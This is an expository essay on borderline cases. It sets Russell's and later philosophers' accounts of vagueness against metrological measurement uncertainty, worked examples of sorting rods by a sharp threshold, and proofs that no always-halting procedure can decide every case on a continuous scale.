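# Borderline cases and finite measurement precision: why no instrument can sort every object by a sharp threshold or into a vague category

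## Vague words, exact numbers and what a measurement reports

A borderline case is an object that neither clearly belongs to a category nor clearly falls outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. No further study of him or of the word would settle the question. "Tall" is a vague category because the rules for using the word set no exact boundary between the people it covers and everyone else. "Heap", "bald", "old" and "blue" are vague in the same way. Other categories, such as "at least 1 metre long" and "exactly 1 metre long", have a sharp threshold, which is a cut-off stated as an exact value. Some real objects are still hard to sort by such a threshold, for different kinds of reasons, and a better instrument helps with only some of them.

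Adding context does not make a vague word precise. "Tall" depends on a comparison group, so a speaker can narrow it to "tall for an eighteenth-century French man", but this only changes which men are borderline cases. More facts may not help either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "Mary has 11 siblings" and "Mary has many siblings". Counting Mary's siblings settles whether the first sentence is true but can leave the second as doubtful as before.

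### The heap

The oldest argument about vague categories is the sorites, from the Greek *soros*, a heap. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. It runs:

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If some number of grains does not make a heap, then one grain more does not make a heap either.
3. Therefore, a million grains do not make a heap.

The second line, the tolerance premise, is that a small enough difference never changes whether something belongs to the category. The name goes back to the philosopher Crispin Wright's work in the 1970s. Nobody objects when the premise is used once, to go from one grain to two. But repeating that simple step until there are a million grains, 999,999 times in all, leads to a false conclusion.

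The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) notes that the argument also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and taking one away never destroys a heap, so a single grain is a heap. The argument applies to any scale where neighbours hardly differ and there is a clear case at one end and a clear non-case at the other. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, used body weight as an example. A man of 100 pounds is thin, and no thin man stops being thin by gaining an ounce, so this man will still be thin after gaining 400 pounds, or 6,400 steps of an ounce each.

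Most philosophers agree that something is wrong with the tolerance premise, but Graff remarks that rejecting it, the obvious response, does not yet solve the puzzle. This is because, in ordinary logic, denying the premise means asserting that some number of grains is not a heap but becomes one when a single grain is added. Nobody who knows how to use the word "heap" can name that number, and most people doubt that there is one.

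The same argument produces no paradox for a category with a sharp threshold, such as "at least 1 metre long". A rod 2 metres long is in this category, and it stays there as we remove a millimetre at a time, for a thousand steps, until it measures exactly 1 metre. Removing the next millimetre takes it out of the category, so the tolerance premise is false, and we can identify the step where it fails. For "exactly 1 metre long", it fails at the first step away from 1 metre, in either direction. The absence of a paradox is a good reason to think that these categories have the boundary "tall" lacks.

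### What a measurement reports

People measure a rod to find out where it lies relative to that boundary, but a measurement gives less information than a bare number suggests. The rules for stating results come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents eight international organisations. (Metrology is the science of measurement.) Its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) calls the quantity that somebody intends to measure the measurand, which here is the length of the rod. A report usually gives a measured value and an uncertainty, which the committee describes as "the doubt about the true value of the measurand that remains" after the measurement.

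A common measure of that doubt is the standard uncertainty, written *u*, which is the standard deviation of the values that could reasonably be given to the quantity being measured. Suppose a laboratory reports a rod's length as 1000.3 millimetres with *u* = 0.2 millimetres. If those values follow a bell curve, the true length lies between 1000.1 and 1000.5 millimetres with a probability of about two thirds, and between 999.9 and 1000.7 with a probability of about 95 per cent. Lengths of 999.98, 1000.0 and 1000.01 millimetres are all still possible.

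People often report a measured value without its uncertainty. The notes to the entry *measurement result* in JCGM's vocabulary allow this when the uncertainty is negligible for the purpose at hand. A greengrocer weighing apples, for example, doesn't need to state it. The uncertainty is no longer negligible when the measured value is close to a limit that matters.

Precision and accuracy are synonyms in everyday speech but have separate meanings here. Precision is how closely repeated readings of the same object agree, and JCGM's entry *measurement precision* notes that people usually express it as a standard deviation. JCGM's entry *measurement accuracy* defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to the true one. For example, a rod that is 1000.0 millimetres long might be measured with two tape measures, one of which has lost 3 millimetres from its end through wear.

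| | Four readings (mm) | Average (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn tape, fine scale | 1003.0, 1002.9, 1003.1, 1003.0 | 1003.0 | 0.08 |
| Sound tape, coarse scale | 998, 1001, 1002, 999 | 1000.0 | 1.8 |

The worn tape is far more precise than the sound but coarser one, yet all its readings are further from the true value than any of the sound tape's. Repeating the measurement reveals the sound tape's scatter, and averaging the readings reduces its effect. Repetition can't reveal or correct the error from the worn tape's missing 3 millimetres, which can be found only by checking the tape against a standard. The stated uncertainty *u* therefore has to cover more than scatter. Someone who used the worn tape and reported only the spread of its readings would give an uncertainty of 0.08 millimetres for a value that is wrong by 3 millimetres.

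### Two questions about one rod

Counting grains cannot sort every pile into heaps and non-heaps, because "heap" has no sharp boundary. "Exactly 1 metre long" seems to have one, but an instrument still cannot sort every rod by it. Every measurement leaves some doubt about the true length, and for a rod near the threshold that doubt covers both sides.

Whether a category has an exact boundary is a separate question from whether anyone can tell on which side of it a given object lies. A patient person can count the grains in a pile of wheat without error, leaving nothing more to find out about the pile, and whether it is a heap may still be open. The category "at least 1 metre long" has an exact boundary, but a rod reported as 1000.1 millimetres with *u* = 0.2 millimetres may lie on either side of it. Such a rod is an unresolved case, meaning that an instrument of that precision cannot place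 it, but this is no evidence that the category is vague.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between relative borderline cases, which are doubtful only given some means of inquiry, and absolute ones, which no inquiry could settle. As an example of the relative kind, murder investigations used to stall when the suspect had an identical twin, but some became decidable once detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described the absolute kind in a 1902 dictionary article. In these cases, the uncertainty comes from the speaker's "habits of language", which don't determine how to classify the case, rather than from anyone's ignorance.

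Confusing the two questions can lead to mistakes in both directions. One is to treat "heap" as a measurement problem, although a better scale won't settle whether something is a heap. The other is to give up on a question that can be answered. "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" sounds unanswerable, but one can find the tail by tracing down from the end of the rib cage. It isn't always obvious in advance which kind of doubt one is facing, and one school of philosophers holds that even "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can locate.

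### Russell's metre

Bertrand Russell's *Vagueness* (1923) argues that all language is vague, including units of measurement, and that the quantitative words of science are merely less vague than "red" or "bald". His main example is the metre, which was then defined as the distance between two marks on a certain rod in Paris at a certain temperature. The marks have a finite width, so "the distance between them" does not pick out one length. If each mark is 10 micrometres wide, the distance between the inner edges is 20 micrometres shorter than the distance between the outer edges. A rod whose length falls between these two distances is longer than a metre by the first measure and shorter by the second. Temperature adds further vagueness, because it is never quite uniform along the rod and nobody can measure it beyond a certain accuracy.

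Russell gave the width of the marks, the uneven warmth of the rod and the limits of thermometers as reasons to conclude that the concept of a metre lacks precision. The first two bear on whether "1 metre" names an exact length at all. They do count against the exactness of the old unit, but they depend on the rod, which metrologists have since dropped from the definition. The limits of thermometers would remain under any definition, but they affect only what people can find out, not what the word means, since a unit could be perfectly exact even if thermometers were bad.

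Russell took the argument further with the second, which then depended on the earth's rotation. The earth is not a rigid body, so different parts of its surface take slightly different times to go round, and every observation also has a margin of error. Some events clearly take less than a second and others clearly take more. Russell wrote that we believe many events in between differ from one another in length, but we cannot say whether any of them lasts more or less than a second. He concluded that "lasts a second" can only usefully mean that no possible accuracy of observation will show whether the event lasts more or less.

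On this proposal, an event lasts a second if nobody could ever show otherwise, so the boundary depends on what anyone can tell. Two events of different lengths can then both last a second. A range of durations replaces the sharp threshold, and the ends of that range depend on how good observation could possibly get, which nobody can state exactly.

Russell saw that any word has a doubtful zone, which he called the penumbra, around its clear cases. A rule against applying the word inside the penumbra would not remove the vagueness, he said, because the penumbra has no exact edge either. Twilight separates day from night, for example, but it is just as unclear when twilight begins. This lack of an exact boundary around the borderline cases is now called higher-order vagueness.

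### A smudged photograph

Russell held that only representations can be vague or precise, not the world itself. He wrote that "things are what they are, and there is an end of it." He called a representation accurate when its parts and their relations correspond one to one with those of the thing represented, and vague when the relation is one-many, so that a single representation fits several different things equally well. A photograph is vague if it is so smudged that it might show Brown or Jones or Robinson. A small-scale map is also vague, because roads with slightly different bends would all yield the same line.

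On this account vagueness comes in degrees, and a vaguer belief has the advantage of being more likely to be true. For example, more heights would make it true that a man is tall than that he is between 6 feet 2 and 6 feet 3. Russell called a belief precise when only one fact would verify it, and accurate when it is both precise and true. Metrologists instead apply "precision" to a set of repeated readings, and a single reading from a coarse tape can still be close to the truth.

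Critics have objected that Russell's definition confuses vagueness with generality. A general word covers many things but need not be vague. "Prime number", for example, applies to infinitely many numbers, and no number is a borderline case. Russell explained the difference in the same paper: many different men would verify "This is a man", but if "man" were a precise idea, the set of facts that would verify the sentence would be quite definite. The word is vague because this set has no definite edge. Two pages later, his definition omits the edge and keeps only the one-many relation. Max Black, in *Vagueness* (1937), held that this confusion "invalidates his neat definition". Russell had also confused the two in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), where he called the memory "I met a man" vague because any man would verify it, which shows only that it is general. Timothy Williamson repeated the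 charge in a 1994 book that became a standard work on the subject, and said that Russell "backslides".

Faulkner (2003), in *Russell and Vagueness*, defends Russell by reading the 1923 paper alongside his theory of knowledge from the same years. In that theory, general and vague words both stand in a one-many relation to things, and the difference lies in the person using them. A word is general when its user understands that it applies to several different objects because of something they share. It is vague when it applies to several objects that have not appeared distinct to the user. On this reading, vagueness is a stage between ignorance and knowledge. Faulkner considers the 1923 definition incomplete rather than wrong, but grants that critics who had only that paper were not unfair. Jorgensen (2011), in *Russell's Leibnizian Concept of Vagueness*, also finds a single consistent theory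 in the paper, by way of Leibniz's account of perception.

The reply clears Russell of inconsistency, but it also shows that his definition is best suited to describing coarse instruments. In one of his examples, two glasses of water, one wholesome and one full of typhoid bacilli, look the same to the naked eye but different under a microscope. Similarly, a tape marked only in centimetres cannot distinguish two rods that differ by a tenth of a millimetre, and a finer tape removes that vagueness by distinguishing them. The vagueness of "heap" is different, because someone who has counted the grains can tell a pile of 400 from a pile of 401 and still not know whether to call either a heap.

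## Sorting a row of rods: what more precision does and does not change

Suppose that 2,001 rods lie in a row, each 0.001 millimetres longer than the one before it, from 999.000 millimetres to 1001.000 millimetres. Someone who knows none of this has to sort them by the sharp threshold "at least one metre", using an instrument whose standard uncertainty is *u*. Every rod has a right answer, with 1,001 rods at least a metre long and 1,000 shorter.

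The sorter needs a rule for when to trust a reading, and a common one requires 95 per cent confidence. If errors follow a bell curve, the sorter checks the range within 1.96*u* of the reading. NIST, the United States standards institute, calls a range of this kind a coverage region. The rod passes if the whole range lies above 1000 millimetres and fails if the whole range lies below. If the range includes 1000, even as an endpoint, the sorter gives no verdict. Readings within 1.96*u* of the threshold therefore form an undecided band, and any rod whose reading falls in it is an unresolved case.

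To keep the counting simple, assume that every reading happens to equal the rod's true length. With *u* = 0.1 millimetres, the band reaches 0.196 millimetres to each side. It takes in 196 rods that are too short, the rod of exactly 1000 millimetres and 196 longer ones, which makes 393. Better instruments leave fewer:

| *u* (mm) | Undecided band (mm) | Passed | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
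| 0.1 | 999.804 to 1000.196 | 804 | 804 | 393 |
| 0.01 | 999.9804 to 1000.0196 | 981 | 981 | 39 |
| 0.001 | 999.99804 to 1000.00196 | 999 | 999 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 999.999804 to 1000.000196 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Most of the benefit comes early. The first tenfold improvement clears 354 rods, the next clears 36 and the last clears 2.

We can also count the ways to sort the row that are consistent with the readings. *The Parametric Closure Problem* (2015), a paper on algorithms, considers which groups of items could lie below a sharp threshold if each value may be off by a fixed amount. When all the items are close enough together, any group could. The 39 rods left at *u* = 0.01 are that close, so if their errors are independent, there are 2<sup>39</sup> (about 550 billion) ways to sort them into those that are too short and those that are not. With three rods left there are eight ways, and with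 one rod there are two.

### The rod on the threshold

The last unresolved rod is exactly 1000 millimetres long. It belongs to the category, since it is at least one metre long. But its length is at the centre of every undecided band, so it stays undecided however small *u* becomes.

Real readings scatter, which adds a small chance of error. If *u* consists entirely of random scatter, this rod's reading will fall outside the band one time in twenty. Half of those readings will be too high, and the sorter will rightly pass the rod, but the other half will be too low, and the sorter will wrongly fail it. These odds are the same at *u* = 0.1 as at *u* = 0.0001, because the scatter and the band shrink together.

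A single point also remains unsortable when the object is known exactly but the boundary is not. *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov, 2015) presents a thought experiment in which a man called Max sorts the numbers from 0 to 1 into those "close to 1" and the rest. He always gives the same answer to the same number, and if he calls a number close to 1, he says the same of every larger number, so there must be a boundary between his two answers. Asking him about the midpoint of the remaining interval halves the uncertainty each time, so ten questions locate the boundary to within about a thousandth and twenty to within about a millionth. But someone who knows the boundary only approximately, however closely, cannot learn which answer Max gives at the boundary itself.

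Removing the rod exactly at the threshold leaves the nearest rods 0.001 millimetres away, so an instrument with *u* = 0.0005 millimetres can sort the remaining 2,000. Moving the threshold to 999.9995 millimetres, halfway between two rods, lets an instrument with *u* = 0.0001 millimetres sort the complete row. In general, an instrument can sort a whole collection if 1.96*u* is smaller than the distance from the threshold to the nearest rod. For example, a shop that stocks only rods of 900 and 1100 millimetres could sort them with a very imprecise tape measure.

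If rods can have any length, there is no gap to rely on. An instrument with *u* = 0.0001 leaves a rod of 1000.0001 millimetres unresolved. One that is ten times better resolves that rod but not one of 1000.00001 millimetres. If lengths are spread evenly over the same two millimetres, the unresolved share is 19.6 per cent at *u* = 0.1 and about one in 5,100 at *u* = 0.0001, and it never reaches zero. Mathematicians can prove that any procedure fails for some case on a continuous scale, though a real rod has no single exact length beyond a certain number of decimal places.

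On a continuous scale, every instrument has a band around the threshold within which it cannot sort rods. A more precise instrument narrows this band but does not eliminate it. The new band lies entirely inside the old one, so the better instrument can sort more rods without creating doubt about those already sorted. If the row has a gap at the threshold, the band can become narrow enough to contain no rods. A finer height gauge, however, does not remove any man from the borderline cases of "tall".

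### "Exactly one metre"

When the same person sorts the rods by "exactly one metre", any rod outside the undecided band is out of the category, so the four instruments rule out 1,608, 1,962, 1,998 and 2,000 rods respectively. None of them confirms that any rod is in the category. Even at *u* = 0.0001, the one remaining rod's reading is consistent with a length of 1000.0001 millimetres.

This is because the range around a reading always has some width. A rod passes "at least one metre" when its whole range lies above 1000 millimetres, but no range can fit inside a single point. Someone who learned that the rods come only in whole thousandths of a millimetre could work out the last rod's length by elimination and then pass it under "at least one metre" as well. That conclusion would depend on knowing how someone made the row, which the instrument cannot measure.

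This changes if the category has some width, such as "between 999.9 and 1000.1 millimetres", which covers 201 of the rods. An instrument with *u* = 0.01 confirms 161 of them, rules out 1,762 other rods and leaves 78 unresolved, 39 at each end. An instrument with *u* = 0.1 confirms none, because the range around each reading is 0.392 millimetres wide and the category only 0.2. An engineer who wants proof that a rod is a metre long therefore has to state how far from a metre it is allowed to be.

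### Rods that an instrument cannot tell apart

The same row can supply a sorites argument. If two readings have *u* = 0.1 millimetres each and independent errors, the difference between them has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141 millimetres. By the 95 per cent rule, the instrument can tell two rods apart only if they differ by more than 0.277 millimetres. Now pick nine rods from the row, of 1001.00, 1000.75, 1000.50 millimetres and so on down to 999.00. Neighbours differ by 0.25 millimetres, so the instrument cannot tell them apart. The argument runs:

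1. The rod of 1001.00 millimetres is at least a metre long.
2. If a rod is at least a metre long, so is any rod that the instrument cannot tell apart from it.
3. Therefore, the rod of 999.00 millimetres is at least a metre long.

Reaching the false conclusion takes eight uses of the second line, the argument's tolerance premise. The first four introduce no error. The premise fails at the fifth, which goes from the 1000.00-millimetre rod to the 999.75-millimetre rod.

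The premise treats "cannot be told apart from" as if it worked like "is equal to". If A is as long as B and B is as long as C, then A is as long as C, but the same inference can fail for lengths that merely cannot be told apart. The instrument cannot distinguish 1001.00 from 1000.75 or 1000.75 from 1000.50, but it can distinguish 1001.00 from 1000.50.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory of preference around this fact. Economists generally assumed that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's counterexample, in which someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If there are 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth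 of a cube more than the last, this person will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but will prefer the first cup to the final one.

Luce called the resulting pattern a semiorder. Each item *x* has a number *f*(*x*), and one item ranks above another only when its number is larger by more than a fixed margin *δ*:

*x* ranks above *y* if and only if *f*(*x*) > *f*(*y*) + *δ*.

For the rods, *f* is the length and *δ* is 0.277 millimetres. The logicians Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later found rules that pick out semiorders without mentioning numbers, which Suzuki sets out:

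- Nothing ranks above itself.
- If *w* ranks above *x* and *y* ranks above *z*, then *w* ranks above *z* or *y* ranks above *x*.
- If *w* ranks above *x* and *x* ranks above *y*, then any other item *z* ranks below *w* or above *y*.

Scott and Suppes proved that if the rankings of a finite set obey these rules, one can reproduce them all by giving each item an exact number and using a single margin. Chains in which an instrument cannot tell neighbouring rods apart are therefore what one should expect if every rod has an exact length and the instrument has a fixed margin, so they are not evidence that the rods' lengths are vague.

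Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov distinguish two arguments that are easily confused here. In a comparative sorites, objects are compared in pairs. Each neighbouring pair is "the same", but the two ends are "different". This can be true without contradiction, as it is of the numbers 0, 0.4 and 0.8 if "the same" means "no more than 0.5 apart". In a classificatory sorites, each object gets a single label, neighbours always share a label, and the two ends have different labels, which is impossible. The nine rods form a comparative chain, and the false conclusion follows only because they are treated as a classificatory one in the argument's second line.

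They also doubt that comparative chains survive careful experiments. People and instruments sometimes judge two identical things to be different and two slightly different things to be the same, but a small difference can still show in how often they give each verdict. Whether the instrument can tell two rods apart therefore depends on how many readings somebody is willing to take. Averaging *n* readings divides the random scatter by √*n*. About 77,000 readings of each rod would separate two neighbours in the original row, which differ by 0.001 millimetres, if all the error is random and the rods stay the same length.

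### "Reads as a metre"

Anyone who knew the rods' true lengths would reject the tolerance premise for "at least one metre". The premise is tempting because it is nearly true of a different category, "reads as at least one metre". With *u* = 0.1 millimetres and random errors, the rod of 1000.000 millimetres reads 1000 or more half the time, and its neighbour of 999.999 does so 49.6 per cent of the time. No single step along the row changes the chance by more than 0.4 percentage points, but over 2,000 steps it falls from almost 100 per cent to almost zero.

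Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov give the example of a big, rusty balance with a fixed weight in the left pan. Close to the tipping point the balance behaves randomly, so one more atom in the right pan can make it very slightly more likely to tip to the right, even though it seems absurd that a single atom could tip it. They show that a sorites argument needs three assumptions that cannot all be true: the same object always gets the same response, every object has close neighbours that get the same response as it does, and a chain of close neighbours connects two objects with different responses. The balance violates the first assumption. Replacing its responses with their probabilities, which do depend consistently on the weight, satisfies the first assumption but violates the second, because the probabilities change along the chain.

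Tzouvaras (2026), in *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, instead explains the change by lapses of attention. On this account, an observer's verdict cannot change during continuous watching, so it must change in a gap between looks. That may be right about people watching a man go bald, but an instrument can read every rod in the row, with no gaps, and its readings will still cross 1000.

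### From a row to a continuum

Dean and Sanders (2025), in *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics*, examine what sorites arguments assume about measurement. One example applies the usual argument to "short", using a line of men whose heights go from 1.2 to 2.2 metres in steps of a millimetre. To describe this line, somebody must already have given each man a number, so that taller men get larger numbers and lengths laid end to end add up. A theorem that Otto Hölder published in 1901 gives conditions under which such numbers exist. The argument therefore relies on exact heights, even though its appeal comes from differences too small to notice. The row of rods likewise relies on exact lengths, since nobody could have made it with steps of 0.001 millimetres by taking single readings with an instrument whose *u* is 0.1.

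The tolerance premise seems safer the smaller the step, and the argument can also be made with no steps at all. The philosophers Zach Weber and Mark Colyvan published such a version in 2010, now known as the continuous sorites. It replaces the tolerance premise with a principle that goes back to Leibniz, that what is true up to the limit is true at the limit. Suppose that every height is either short or not short, and that all the short heights lie below all the others. Then the two groups meet at some height *s*. Both short heights and heights that are not short lie as close to *s* as one likes, so by the principle *s* is both short and not short.

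A sharp threshold violates the principle that if every length in a sequence has a property, the limit has it too. Rods of 999.9, 999.99, 999.999 millimetres and so on are all less than a metre long, but the limit of these lengths is exactly a metre. Coming from above, 1000.1, 1000.01 and so on are all at least a metre, and so is their limit. The boundary has to belong to one side, so the principle fails for the other. Dean and Sanders point out that mathematicians gave up the principle as a general law long ago. For example, the sums 1, 1 + 1/8, 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 and so on are all ratios of whole numbers, but their limit is not.

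Any rod shorter than a metre could be a little longer and still be shorter than a metre. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov accept premises of this kind because the size of the increase can depend on the rod's current length. If a rod of 999 millimetres repeatedly grows by half the length it needs to reach 1000, it measures 999.5, then 999.75, then 999.875, and never reaches 1000.

Dean and Sanders add their own argument, the covering sorites. It assumes that every height lies inside a small interval whose heights all get the same verdict. The Heine–Borel theorem, a standard result about the number line, then implies that finitely many of these intervals overlap all the way from one end to the other, so every height gets the same verdict. The argument fails for "at least one metre" because the assumption is false at a single length, 1000 millimetres. Any interval around that length includes some lengths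 that are too short.

Both arguments also depend on the number line having no gaps. If it contained only computable numbers, those a program can calculate to any number of digits, a category could have its edge at a missing number, and the premises about the category could all be true without a contradiction. Dean and Sanders suggest that one could therefore resist the paradoxes by saying that they rely on too idealised a picture of the continuum. This might help with "short", but it makes no difference to the rods. Their boundary is at 1000, which is computable, so the boundary is still there and the premises still fail at it.

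### How exact the band's edges are

The undecided band for *u* = 0.1 runs from 999.804 to 1000.196 millimetres, but these limits are approximate because 1.96 is a rounded number. With the closer value 1.95996, the rods at the two edges fall just outside the band, so 391 are unresolved instead of 393. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent would increase the number to 515.

A larger problem is that *u* is itself an estimate, often the standard deviation of several measurements of one object. A standard deviation from ten readings is typically off by about 24 per cent. If a laboratory reports *u* = 0.1, the true spread could easily be 0.076 or 0.124, leaving 297 or 487 rods unresolved.

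A standard remedy is to widen the band by using Student's t distribution, which allows for the spread being an estimate. After ten readings, this replaces 1.96 with 2.26, and 453 rods are unresolved. After two readings, the figure is 12.7, and the band covers the whole row. Metrologists disagree on the best treatment. Pernot and Berthet (2022) describe an ongoing debate over how a revised edition of JCGM's guide should handle this kind of uncertainty. The aim is to reconcile the parts of the guide that treat probability as a long-run frequency with those that treat it as a degree of belief.

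The uncertainty about *u* does not require an endless series of further uncertainties, because probabilities of probabilities always reduce to ordinary ones, as Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov show using an old theorem. If somebody picks at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, the chance of heads is one half, just as with a fair coin. One can derive Student's t in the same way, by blending bell curves of many different widths into one. This still requires a judgement about how likely each width is, so the edges of the band depend partly on that judgement. The result resembles higher-order vagueness, in which the borderline cases have no exact boundary either. With the rods, however, more readings reduce the doubt, and the threshold stays at 1000 millimetres.

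## Why no procedure can decide every case on a continuous scale

In the row of rods, each instrument had a fixed precision, and better instruments narrowed the undecided band without removing it. Sorting by a sharp threshold would still fail if a laboratory could measure any rod as finely as anyone asked and its stated margins of error were never wrong. There are two reasons. First, even with unlimited time, no procedure that always stops is right about every length. Second, a device that has to choose within a fixed time will sometimes not have chosen when the time is up, even if either choice would have been acceptable.

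### What finite readings can confirm

Each reading from this laboratory is a range, with the true length strictly between its ends. A procedure can keep taking narrower readings, but if it ever stops, it has used only finitely many. Those readings overlap in a range that still has some width, and a rod of any length in that range could have produced them. The procedure's verdict therefore applies to all of those lengths.

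If a rod is 1000.003 millimetres long, a reading that narrows its length to a range 0.002 millimetres wide confirms that it is longer than 1000 millimetres, because the whole range lies above 1000. A smaller excess needs a finer reading, but some reading is always fine enough. A rod of exactly 1000 millimetres is not longer than 1000, but no reading is fine enough to confirm this, because every range around 1000 includes slightly greater lengths.

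| Statement | When it is true | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 1000 mm | A fine enough reading confirms it | A fine enough reading refutes it, unless the length is exactly 1000 |
| At least 1000 mm | A fine enough reading confirms it, unless the length is exactly 1000 | A fine enough reading refutes it |
| Exactly 1000 mm | No reading confirms it | A fine enough reading refutes it |
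| Not exactly 1000 mm | A fine enough reading confirms it | No reading refutes it |

A statement is confirmable if readings can establish it whenever it is true, and refutable if they can rule it out whenever it is false. "Longer than 1000" is confirmable but not refutable, while "exactly 1000" is refutable but not confirmable. The same applies to physical constants. *Space-time structure may be topological and not geometrical* (2020) gives the example that no experiment can verify that a neutrino's mass is exactly 0.05 electronvolts.

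Suppose that some procedure always stops and is right about every length. Given a rod of exactly 1000 millimetres, it must eventually answer that the rod is not longer than 1000 millimetres. But the readings it used also fit a slightly longer rod, and for that rod the answer would be wrong. So a procedure for a sharp threshold can always stop or be right whenever it stops, but it cannot do both.

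Decimal digits do not avoid the problem. If a rod's length in metres starts with 1, the rod is at least a metre long, whatever the other digits are. But to print that first digit, the laboratory must already know that the rod is not shorter than a metre, and no reading shows this for a rod of exactly one metre.

*Decisions over Sequences* (2022) proves that if a rule stops on every infinite sequence of digits, there is a fixed number of digits beyond which it never reads. Otherwise, for every number of digits, some sequence would make the rule read further. Infinitely many of these sequences would share a first digit, infinitely many of those would also share a second, and so on. The rule would then never stop on the sequence made up of the shared digits. So even when somebody can supply every digit of a length, a rule that always stops sorts by the length cut off after a fixed number of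 digits.

The same limit appears in software. Most programs round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so their comparisons always finish, but they compare only the rounded numbers. *An Imperative Language for Verified Exact Real-Number Computation* (Bauer, Park and Simpson, 2024) describes Clerical, a programming language that computes with unrounded numbers. In Clerical, the test *x* < *y* runs forever when *x* and *y* are equal.

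### The same result in topology

Topology, the branch of mathematics that studies continuity, has a general form of this result. A set of lengths is open if, for each length in it, all sufficiently close lengths are also in it. "Longer than 1000" describes an open set, but "at least 1000" does not, because it includes 1000 but nothing shorter. *Pointfree topology and constructive mathematics* (Manuell, 2023) introduces open sets as the properties that measurements can verify. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) states that a statement is confirmable exactly when the cases that make it true form an open set, refutable exactly when the cases that make it false form an open set, and decidable exactly when both sets are open.

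If two statements are confirmable, so is their conjunction, because one can check them in turn. But the conjunction of infinitely many confirmable statements may not be. For example, "less than 1001", "less than 1000.1", "less than 1000.01" and so on are each confirmable, but together they amount to "at most 1000", which is not confirmable.

On the whole number line, the only decidable statements are those that are true of every length or of none. An equivalent form is that every continuous function from the real line to the set {0, 1} is constant. To see why, suppose that a procedure always stops and always gives the same length the same verdict, 0 or 1. Every length then lies inside a small interval of lengths that get its verdict, which is what continuity means for a function with only these two values. The proof goes as follows:

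1. Suppose that some length *a* gets verdict 0 and another length *b* gets verdict 1.
2. Cut the interval between them in half. Whatever verdict the midpoint gets, one of the halves has ends with different verdicts. Keep that half and cut it again.
3. The intervals shrink towards a single length *s*, which has some small interval around it where all verdicts agree.
4. After enough cuts, the interval that remains fits inside that small one, but its two ends have different verdicts. This is a contradiction, so every length gets the same verdict.

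Dean and Sanders's covering sorites has the same structure. It relies on the assumption that every length is classified the same way as all lengths close enough to it. This is false for the category "at least one metre" but true for any procedure that always stops and never contradicts itself, so no such procedure can match the category.

Real readings also scatter, so they seldom rule anything out with certainty. Genin and Kelly extend the correspondence to this case by requiring methods to keep the chance of error below any chosen limit and to become increasingly likely to reach the truth as data accumulate. The same pattern holds for a coin, where enough tosses will reveal a bias but no number of tosses can verify that the chance of heads is exactly one half.

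The probability that a rod's length exactly equals the threshold is usually zero. If lengths vary smoothly, the procedure will therefore almost never run forever. But there is still no limit on how long it may run, because a rod's length can be arbitrarily close to the threshold.

### Comparison with a margin

Anyone who needs a procedure that always stops can have one by asking for slightly less. Choose any margin *e* greater than zero and replace the question "is the length above or below *t*?" with two statements that overlap:

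- The length is more than *t* − *e*.
- The length is less than *t* + *e*.

At least one of these claims is true of every length, and both are confirmable. The procedure tests them in parallel and reports whichever it confirms first, so it always stops and its report is always true. Bauer and colleagues call this a soft comparison.

With *t* = 1000 millimetres and *e* = 0.1, one reading with an error below 0.1 is enough. If the reading is 1000 or more, the report is "more than 999.9", and otherwise it is "less than 1000.1". A rod of 1000.03 millimetres might measure 1000.08 on Monday and 999.97 on Tuesday. It would then get a different report each day, but both reports would be true.

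A smaller *e* narrows the overlap but can't remove it. A better procedure can't make the reports repeatable either, because if the same length always got the same report, the halving argument would apply and every rod would get the same report. Any procedure that always stops and gives different reports for very long and very short rods must therefore give inconsistent reports for some length. Testing laboratories also leave margins around a limit, called guard bands, but they do so to control the risk of a wrong verdict.

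### Buridan's principle

In *Buridan's Principle* (2012), the American computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues that no physical device can guarantee to finish a soft comparison by any deadline, even though such a comparison may give either report in a close case. He starts from an old problem in which a donkey midway between two identical bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The problem is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, although he may not have invented it.

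Put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1, and let *A*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) be the donkey's position at time *t* if it starts at *x*. Once it reaches a bale, it stays there. Lamport's proof then runs:

1. A donkey that starts at a bale remains there, so *A*<sub>*t*</sub>(0) = 0 and *A*<sub>*t*</sub>(1) = 1.
2. The donkey is a physical mechanism, and its position at time *t* depends continuously on where it started.
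3. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. For some starting position, the donkey is therefore between the bales at time *t*.
4. By continuity, nearby starting positions also leave it between the bales, so there is a whole range of them.
5. This holds for any *t*, including times long enough for the donkey to starve.

Lamport's general principle is that no device can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. The principle holds even when there is no right answer, as with Buridan's ass, which stood between two bales of hay and could have eaten either.

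Suppose, as a simple model, that the donkey's distance from the midpoint doubles every second until the donkey reaches a bale. It arrives after about 9 seconds from *x* = 0.501 and after about 19 seconds from *x* = 0.500001, but from *x* = 0.5 it never arrives. The share of starting positions that leave the donkey undecided halves every second, falling to about one in a thousand after 10 seconds and about one in a million after 20, but it never reaches zero.

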